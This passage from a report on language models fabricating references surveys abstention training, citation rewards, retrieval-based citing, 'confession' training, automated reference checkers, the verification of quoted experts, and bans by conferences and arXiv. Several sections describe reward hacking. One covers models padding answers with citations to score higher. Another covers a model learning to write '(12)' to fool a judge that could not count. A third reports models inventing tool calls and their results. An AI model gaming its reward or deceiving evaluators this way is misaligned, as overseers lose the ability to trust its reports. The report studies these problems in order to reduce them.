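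None of these experiments seems to have tested references. Mohamadi and colleagues found that abstention learned on one set of medical questions carried over to another, but the difference between answering questions and citing papers may be larger. Naboulsi trained a classifier to recognise general falsehoods from the internal activity of an 8-billion-parameter model, but the classifier did no better than chance at recognising that model's fabricated citations. A classifier trained on citations reached an AUC of 0.89 on new questions. The model's internal activity therefore contains information that could help it abstain, but abstention training may need to include references to make use of it.

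### Paying for citations

Training can also reward a model for citing sources, and if nobody checks those sources, the model may simply cite more. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal model whose reward included points for citations. During training, citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. In 84 test answers, a program found 12 case names, all in the correct form. Five were "Boxx v. Long", and another was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The program sometimes cut names short, so the number of fabricated cases is unknown.

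Naboulsi built a scorer that used only surface features of the citations, such as their number and format. It rated the post-trained model's answer above the base model's in 86 percent of pairs, almost entirely because it had more citations. This advantage nearly disappeared when both answers had the same number. The result shows that a poorly designed reward could favour fabrication, but not that the rewards developers actually used did so.

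Some rewards check only the form of a citation. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which trains models to write and answer peer reviews, gives a base score of 1 if the citations in the text match the reference list and −1 otherwise. Citations to nonexistent papers would pass that part of the reward as long as the reference list included them.

*DR Tulu* (2025) describes a stricter reward for a model that writes research reports from retrieved documents. One part is the share of cited identifiers that belong to stored passages:

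identifiers found in the store / all identifiers cited

For the other part, a second language model checks each claim against the passages cited for it. A fully supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.5 and an unsupported one 0. A claim without a citation loses points only if the second model classifies it as needing one.

With such a reward, a model gains nothing in the first part by inventing an identifier, but it may still gain by citing real but irrelevant works. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) weights support at 0.6 and structure at 0.4, so a well-structured answer whose citations support nothing still earns 0.4. Its judge also rates a statement as "partially supported" when a small part of it contradicts the passage, which a medical auditor could well count as a quotation error.

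When the reward gives more weight to whether a source supports the claim, the judge's mistakes matter more. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites earlier findings that a model can learn to mislead when its evaluator cannot fully check a claim. A citation judge that sees only a short passage cannot fully check one, because the passage may leave out a condition stated elsewhere in the paper. *HERALD* (2026), which audits rewards for proving that a document was retrieved, recommends testing separately whether the scorer can be fooled and whether the trained model has learned to fool it. The second test matters because a loophole in the scorer does no harm until training leads the model to use it.

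### Letting software write the reference

The most reliable way to stop fabricated references is still to let the model output only the identifiers of retrieved documents and have an ordinary program fill in the details. If the model makes up an identifier, the program finds no match and rejects it. Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found no fabricated references in early versions of three academic search tools, Scopus AI, Elicit and SciSpace.

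The program compares only identifiers, so it can't tell whether a passage supports the sentence that cites it. In Tay's example, a retrieved passage places Singapore's first public branch library in Queenstown. If the model wrote that the library was in another district and attached that passage's identifier, the sentence would pass even though the passage contradicts it. To catch this quotation error, a person or another program has to read both texts and judge whether the passage supports the sentence. Tay notes that automated methods for this exist but are not foolproof.

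A few other errors can get through. If the database has the wrong year for a paper, perhaps because it merged a preprint with the published version, every reference to that paper will repeat the mistake. The model could also name a nonexistent work in its ordinary prose, for instance because a retrieved paper cites it, and the program would have to look for such mentions separately.

Training can improve the model's choice of document. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper cited in a passage after the citation has been removed. The model can take up to five actions, such as searching or reading a result, before it must choose one of the papers it retrieved. The reward treats the paper that the original author cited as the correct answer, which is convenient but imperfect. If other fields resemble medicine, about one in six such citations does not properly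 support the text, and a different paper might support it better.

### Naming documents from memory

A model can also learn to name the documents it was trained on, without the search tool that an identifier system needs. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues showed this with synthetic data in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024). In *Cite Pretrain* (2025), Huang, Chen and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia, arXiv papers, web pages and newly written documents, using each document's title as its identifier.

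When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on documents with the title added at the end, only 2.4 percent of its citations on questions about scientific papers named the right paper. They then generated practice questions, some asking for facts from a named document and others asking which documents supported a fact. This raised the share to 32.6 percent. In a test on the newly written documents, repeating the original text instead of using practice questions made the model much better at naming a document from its full text, but slightly worse at naming the source of its own answer.

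About two-thirds of the citations were still wrong after the better training, although some of those papers may also have supported the answer. The software let the model choose only from titles in the collection, so every cited title was real. The method replaces fabricated references with wrong attributions, which readers can look up. Citing from memory worked better than citing retrieved documents when the search results were poor, but worse when they were good. The collection had 390 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a normal training corpus, so it is unclear how well a model could learn to name billions of documents.

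### Asking the model to report its failures

Another approach is to train the model to disclose errors in its answers. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method, developed at OpenAI. After answering, the model writes a confession that lists what a good answer should have done and where its own fell short. The reward for the confession depends only on its honesty, and admitting a failure does not reduce the reward for the answer.

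A model can also deceive the judge of its confession, but Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth is usually easier. In one experiment, they asked for letters with a set number of words in each sentence, and deliberately used a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100 percent. Even the weak judge could verify a failure once the confession had pointed it out.

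Fabricated references are a harder case. Barak and colleagues found that models were more likely to miss a failure when they were confused than when they had broken a rule deliberately. A model that has pieced together a plausible reference from memory may have no sign that it is false. The model could still report that it had not looked the reference up, which would tell the reader what to check. Barak and colleagues do not report testing references, and they note that a confession comes after the error and does not prevent it.

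### When the checker searches a contaminated web

Training with a reward for real references works only as well as the check. Let *q* be the probability that the checker accepts a fabricated reference, and assume that it accepts every real one. If the penalty is meant to enforce a threshold of *t*, answering now pays whenever

p > t − (1 − t)·q / (1 − q)

With a confidence threshold of 75 percent and a perfect checker, the model should withhold a reference it is 60 percent sure of. If the checker accepts more than 37.5 percent of fabricated references, the model's expected reward is higher for offering that reference than for withholding it. If the checker accepts 75 percent of them, the same is true of every guess, however unlikely it is to be right.

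Naboulsi's checker gives an idea of realistic error rates. It looked up citations in databases, then had a language model search the web for those it could not confirm. It caught 78 percent of the fabricated citations in a sample of 150 that Naboulsi labelled by hand. Even if it had accepted the other 22 percent as real, the effective threshold would fall only from 75 to 68 percent. The database step was a weak point, since only 12 of 20 citations it had accepted were correct.

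The average error rate of a checker that searches the web understates the danger, because the checker is more likely to accept fabricated references that are already widely repeated. A search is unlikely to confirm a newly invented reference, which has left no trace online. But the nonexistent Williamson article appears in dozens of bibliographies, and a chatbot with web search has already described it as real. A model trained with such a checker could therefore learn to favour fabricated references that are already in circulation. Training meant to make the model honest would then spread the most repeated fabrications, though nobody seems to have tested this.

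A stricter checker accepts only the document itself or the publisher's record of it. This closes the loophole but penalises the model for citing real works that the databases lack, so it may stop citing theses and regional journals. Naboulsi dealt with a similar problem by classing court cases missing from the legal database as unverifiable instead of fabricated. In training, a developer could give unverifiable references a reward of zero, the same as for abstaining. This would remove the penalty for citing obscure real works, but also for inventing ones that look equally obscure.

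A checker can also change during training. Partway through Naboulsi's study, the share of citations that the web-searching model judged fabricated rose from 37 to 49 percent and stayed there, although the mix of citations had hardly changed. Naboulsi could not establish why. If a checker used for the reward shifted in this way, the model being trained would face a different standard later in its training.

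Honesty training can still work under these conditions if it rewards claims that a checker can verify without the web. The system's log records whether the model ran a search and whether the cited document was among the results. A reward based on the log can teach the model not to present a reference from memory as one it has looked up, though it cannot establish that the document is sound.

### What developers report

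Developers have begun to test whether models admit that a search tool is broken. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool does not work. The model fails if its final message does not acknowledge the problem. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. This ratio does not show how often either model failed. A model can also pass while giving a reference from memory, as long as it mentions the broken tool.

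The card's separate test of hallucinations uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI measures whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the reported one. It found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither measure separates invented sources from other mistakes. The test also leaves out errors that no user noticed, and a convincing fabricated reference is easy to miss. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations (Fortune, 2026).

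According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model avoided hallucination in 84.8 percent of cases when a prompt called for a tool it did not have. The figure for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 was 26.0 percent. Older models had often made up a tool call and its result, as though they had queried a database. When the prompt referred to a missing attachment or left a placeholder unfilled, Mythos Preview avoided hallucination in 93.8 percent of cases. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

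| Model | What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Failure to acknowledge a broken search tool | A tenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's rate |
| GPT-6 Astra | Factual errors in conversations that users had flagged | Substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No hallucination when a tool is missing | 84.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No hallucination when context is missing | 93.8% |

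Both companies have released newer models since. None of these results shows how often the models fabricate references, though the tests with missing tools come close to reproducing one common cause. A developer could measure that rate by running an elicitation study with search on and off, and report how often the model abstained.

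## Detecting invented references and experts

Better training of language models will not remove the invented sources already in print, and authors will keep submitting manuscripts that contain new ones. Several programs can check a reference list, but editors still have to check quoted experts by hand.

### How a reference checker works

Most reference checkers follow the same steps:

1. **Extract.** The program finds the reference list in the document and splits it into entries.
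2. **Parse.** It divides each entry into authors, title, journal, year and identifiers.
3. **Query.** It searches one or more databases for matching works.
4. **Compare.** It scores how closely each result agrees with the entry.
5. **Decide.** It passes or flags the entry according to the best score.

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe a simple checker of this kind. A language model parses the entry, and the program looks for similar papers in Semantic Scholar. It rates the match on title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines the ratings:

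score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more counts as verified, 60 to 79 as partly supported, and anything lower as likely hallucinated.

Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 fabricated references that the detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025. The checker rated 66 as likely hallucinated and 28 as partly supported, and passed six. It caught most of the fabrications by their author names, even though its formula gives the title more than twice as much weight. The average rating was 62 for titles and 8 for authors.

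If the program cannot read the authors or the journal, it uses the title's rating in their place. One fabricated reference had a real title, a third of its authors right and no readable journal. It scored 60 for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the journal, and passed with a total of 83.3. The test used 100 fabricated references and no real ones, so a program that flagged everything would have caught them all, and the result does not show how often the checker raises false alarms.

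Mistakes in the first two steps carry through to the last. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested a more elaborate checker, CiteTracer, on real references and on copies they had altered. It labelled 3.3 percent of the real references as hallucinated when it read them from structured bibliography files, and 6.8 percent when it read them from PDFs.

CiteTracer searches in stages, starting with references it has already verified and ending with the open web. It has a separate category for entries where the evidence is inconclusive. Li and colleagues gave it 957 references that conference chairs had judged to be fabricated. It labelled 929 as hallucinated and 28 as inconclusive, and passed none as real.

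### Five tools on 104 references

Badalova and Mayr compared five checkers on the reference lists of three documents. They had verified all 104 references by hand and judged 71 sound and 33 problematic. The table below shows each checker's sensitivity and specificity, calculated from their counts. The last column shows the positive predictive value calculated for a collection in which 0.27 percent of references are fabricated, the rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central.

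| Tool | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 0.27% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32/33 = 97% | 35/71 = 49% | 0.52% |
| CheckIfExist | 31/33 = 94% | 37/71 = 52% | 0.53% |
| Hallucinator | 29/33 = 88% | 43/71 = 61% | 0.60% |
| HalRef | 24/33 = 73% | 18/71 = 25% | 0.26% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18/33 = 55% | 51/71 = 72% | 0.52% |

RefChecker was the most sensitive tool. At this rate, 270 of every 100,000 references are fabricated, and RefChecker would flag 262 of them along with about 50,600 real ones, so only one flag in 194 would be correct. HalRef flagged a slightly larger share of the sound references than of the problematic ones, which is no better than picking references at random.

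The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. The 33 also included wrong DOIs and other bibliographic errors. But even at the upper end of the Wilson interval for RefChecker's specificity (38 to 61 percent), more than 99 percent of its flags would be false alarms.

RefChecker must have wrongly flagged a far smaller share of real references when its developers used it. Russinovich and colleagues reported likely hallucinations in under 1 percent of references at most of the conferences they audited, which would be impossible if the program had flagged half of the real ones. They ignored differences in year or venue and searched the web again for anything unresolved. Badalova and Mayr may have counted milder warnings as flags, or their documents may have been unusually hard to read.

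### Second checks and repeated flags

A second check can remove most false alarms if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Suppose it clears 99 percent of the real references that RefChecker flagged in the example above, but still flags 95 percent of the fabricated ones. That leaves 249 fabricated references and about 506 real ones, so a third of the references still flagged are fabricated. Searching the same database again would remove far fewer false alarms, because a thesis missing from it the first time would still be missing.

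Another option is to act only on papers with several flagged references. This requires a checker with fairly high specificity, since one with RefChecker's tested specificity would flag about 25 references in a paper whose 50 references are all real. The next table covers 10,000 papers with 50 references each and assumes a specificity of 99 percent and a sensitivity of 97 percent. As before, 0.27 percent of the references are fabricated, and each affected paper contains four of them.

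| Flags required | Affected papers caught (of 338) | Sound papers flagged (of 9,662) | Share of flagged papers that are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 338 | 3,816 | 8% |
| 2 | 338 | 864 | 28% |
| 3 | 337 | 133 | 72% |
| 4 | 313 | 15 | 95% |

In practice the result would be worse, because hard-to-find real works cluster in certain papers, such as those on local history. A high threshold also misses papers with only one or two fabricated references, which made up 91 percent of the affected papers in Topaz's audit. If it required three flags, the checker would catch fewer than one in ten papers with a single fabricated reference.

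### Naser's three filters

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser tested three ways to filter out invented references without a database. Two are for people who ask a model for references. They rely on the tendency of invented references to change from one answer to the next.

- **Agreement between models.** When only one of the ten models gave a title, it matched a real paper in 16.5 percent of cases. The share was 87.4 percent for titles that two models gave and 95.6 percent for three or more.
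- **Repetition.** Naser put each prompt to each model three times. References that appeared only once matched a real paper in 28.6 percent of cases, and those that appeared at least twice in 88.9 percent.

These figures may overstate how well the filters work. In some prompts, every model chose from the same list of real papers, so their citations could match even if none came from memory. Agreement between related models is also weaker evidence that a work exists. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano had 54 percent of their combined titles in common, while most pairs shared 15 to 25 percent. The agreement filter discards real but obscure works that only one model cites, and both filters can pass an invented title made of stock terms, such as "Education governance and datafication".

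The third filter is a classifier that uses only the text of the reference. Its 27 features include the number of authors, the year and the length of the journal's name. Fabricated references had fewer authors on average, and 5 percent of them used "et al.", compared with 22 percent of real ones. The best version had an AUC of 0.876. On references from models left out of the training data, the AUC averaged 0.834 and ranged from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

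An editor could run this classifier on a manuscript, but it would probably do worse there, because a journal's house style often determines whether a reference uses "et al.". The classifier also partly learned to recognise careless entries, since many of the references that Naser labelled as hallucinated were real works with wrong details. Naser suggests using it to cut database lookups by 40 to 60 percent, but a fabricated reference that looks ordinary would then never be looked up.

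### Working identifiers and empty records

A checker that only tests whether an identifier works will pass many chimeric references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* gives an example from NeurIPS 2025. The reference credits Alex Wang and four others with "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", but its arXiv number leads to a real paper with a different title and authors. Ansari classed a misused identifier as the main fault in four of the 100 fabricated references, and as an additional fault in 29.

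Comparing titles as well would catch that reference, but not one in *Testing Our Foundations* that gives the correct title, venue and DOI of a real paper on AI code generation. The three authors it lists are prominent in the field but did not write the paper, so only comparing authors would reveal the error.

Comparing references with publishers' records also produces false alarms. *Testing Our Foundations* examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's data was wrong. Another 338 were acceptable variants or committee reports, which people cite in many ways. Only 225 had errors in the author list, and most of those left out an author.

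Citation-only records make lookups less reliable over time. A checker will flag a newly invented reference because a search finds nothing. Once Google Scholar has a record of the reference, the checker may pass it, unless the check requires the document itself or the publisher's record. Nobody seems to have measured how much this reduces the share of invented references that checkers catch.

Storing earlier results creates a similar risk. CiteTracer adds each reference it verifies to its memory and looks there first the next time, so one mistaken approval could carry over to every later paper that cites the same work.

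### Verifying a quoted expert

There seem to be no published error rates for software that verifies quoted experts. An editor has to combine several kinds of evidence, each of which can mislead.

| Check | Most useful result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the employer | A denial that the person works there | A company that invented the person may vouch for them |
| Look for publications | Work on the subject from the stated institution | Many real experts publish nothing, and names are often shared |
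| Look for older traces | An independent mention from before the article | A newcomer may have none, and marketers can create a website in advance |
| Compare with known stock names | A reason to look further | Real people have these names too |

Asking the employer whether a quoted expert works there is most reliable when the employer doesn't benefit from the quotation. EFF could say at once that it had never employed the people News-USA Today had quoted. The check is much less reliable for personas that marketers invent, because the supposed employer benefits from the publicity. In those cases an editor needs evidence from outside the company, such as an entry in a professional register.

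Other sites may copy an article within hours, so a search for an expert it mentions can return several pages that all derive from that article. Limiting the search to pages published before the article excludes these copies.

Publication records can also expose a reference that falsely lists real people as co-authors. *Testing Our Foundations* reports finding no record that the three people named in a doubtful reference had ever published together. This is only supporting evidence, since every group of co-authors has a first paper together.

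Some fabricated names are obvious placeholders, such as the "John Smith and Jane Doe" and "Firstname Lastname" that Ansari found in NeurIPS papers. Names like Sarah Chen, one of EFF's supposed experts, are harder to judge. To use made-up figures, suppose that 1 percent of quoted experts are invented, and that 1 percent of invented experts but only 0.01 percent of real ones are named Sarah Chen. A quoted Sarah Chen would then have about an even chance of being real, so the name would be reason enough to phone and check that she exists, but too little evidence to accuse anyone of inventing her.

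A detector of machine-written text such as Pangram cannot replace any of these checks. It estimates whether a person or a model wrote the text, and Badalova and Mayr point out that it does not test whether a reference exists. A person may paste an invented reference into their own work, and most of the Wikipedia articles that Pangram flagged for Wiki Education cited only real sources.

### Checking whether a source supports the claim

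Tay found that academic search tools almost never invent references, but they can still cite a real paper for something it does not say. Programs that look for such quotation errors retrieve the source, select the passages closest to the claim and use a language model to check whether those passages support it.

There is little evidence on how accurate these programs are. In a small check, Fan and colleagues' automated judge agreed with human annotators on 88 percent of content decisions, and the two judges in *OpenBioRQ* gave different error rates for the same citations. A program that cannot get past a paywall may have to judge a paper from its abstract alone.

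A moderately accurate check is more useful for finding quotation errors than fabricated references, because quotation errors are much more common. If 17 percent of quotations are wrong, roughly the rate in medical journals, about 60 percent of the flags from a check with 88 percent sensitivity and specificity would be correct. If the check were equally accurate at detecting fabricated references, and 0.27 percent of references were fabricated, only about 2 percent of its flags would be correct.

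Letting models search in several steps seems to help them find errors. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested models on 390 legal examples and allowed up to 30 steps for each. All the models found more errors this way than when they answered directly. Claude Code, a commercial agent with its own search procedure, had the best precision.

### Rejections and bans

Conferences have acted faster than most journals. The chairs of ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, rejected 647 submissions because of fabricated references, by Li and colleagues' count. ICLR treats such references as a violation of its code of ethics.

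According to ACL, the chairs of its 2026 conference found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 papers they had already accepted. An automated system flagged possible problems, and senior members of the programme committee confirmed that the references did not exist. The chairs then rejected the papers, and the authors have to resubmit them through the normal process.

EMNLP's rule is stricter. GPTZero says its software will check every reference in every submission, and the committee will examine those it flags. Any unverifiable reference may get a paper rejected and all its authors barred from the conference in 2026 and 2027. An unverifiable reference may be real, so under this wording an author could be barred for two years for citing a real thesis that nobody can find.

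GPTZero's flags need human review. In a test by Li and colleagues, its checker wrongly flagged 372 of 1,001 real references. They were comparing it with their own tool, but the real references included ordinary variations, such as abbreviated venue names, that a checker has to handle.

arXiv announced its penalty in May 2026. Authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked machine output, such as hallucinated references, face a one-year ban. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and complaints from readers to find such papers, and normally holds all co-authors responsible. After the ban, authors may have to submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

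Publishers' rules vary. *Testing Our Foundations* notes that the computing society ACM may retract papers over integrity problems caused by AI, and that one of its journals lists fabricated references as grounds for rejection without review. Publishers seem to have released little about how accurate their screening is. Topaz and colleagues want automated checks before peer review and a search of papers already published, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

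The main argument for penalties is that a fabricated reference shows the authors did not check their work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, said this means "we can't trust anything in the paper". In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), the research-integrity specialist Anna Abalkina welcomes the ban as a measure against paper mills and notes that authors can appeal.

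Dietterich's inference is reasonable for a paper with ten fabricated references but weak for a paper with one. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references* quotes a researcher who compares such references to typos that leave a paper's conclusions unchanged, and treats this as evidence that many citations are perfunctory. The comparison to typos fails when a central claim depends on the fabricated reference.

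Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, told Times Higher Education that arXiv would struggle to judge thousands of cases and appeals a year, but that enforcing the ban only occasionally would deter few authors. The workload has since grown. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv began limiting submissions in October because its moderators could not keep up. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts that month's total at 42,000 papers.

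At that volume, even a very accurate check would harm innocent authors. Suppose arXiv checked every paper, and one real reference in 10,000 was still wrongly judged fabricated after human review. With 50 references per paper, about 210 sound papers a month would contain such a mistake. If a ban required two fabricated references, and the mistakes were independent, only about one sound paper every two months would qualify for a ban. Some careless authors would escape a ban under this rule, but correcting the paper is enough for most single fabrications.

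Checks before submission carry much less risk, because an author can answer a false alarm by supplying a link to the work. They are also cheap; Russinovich and colleagues checked one conference's papers for about four cents each. But authors will ignore a checker that questions half of their references, so these tools also need a specificity much closer to 99 percent than to the 49 percent RefChecker achieved in Badalova and Mayr's test.
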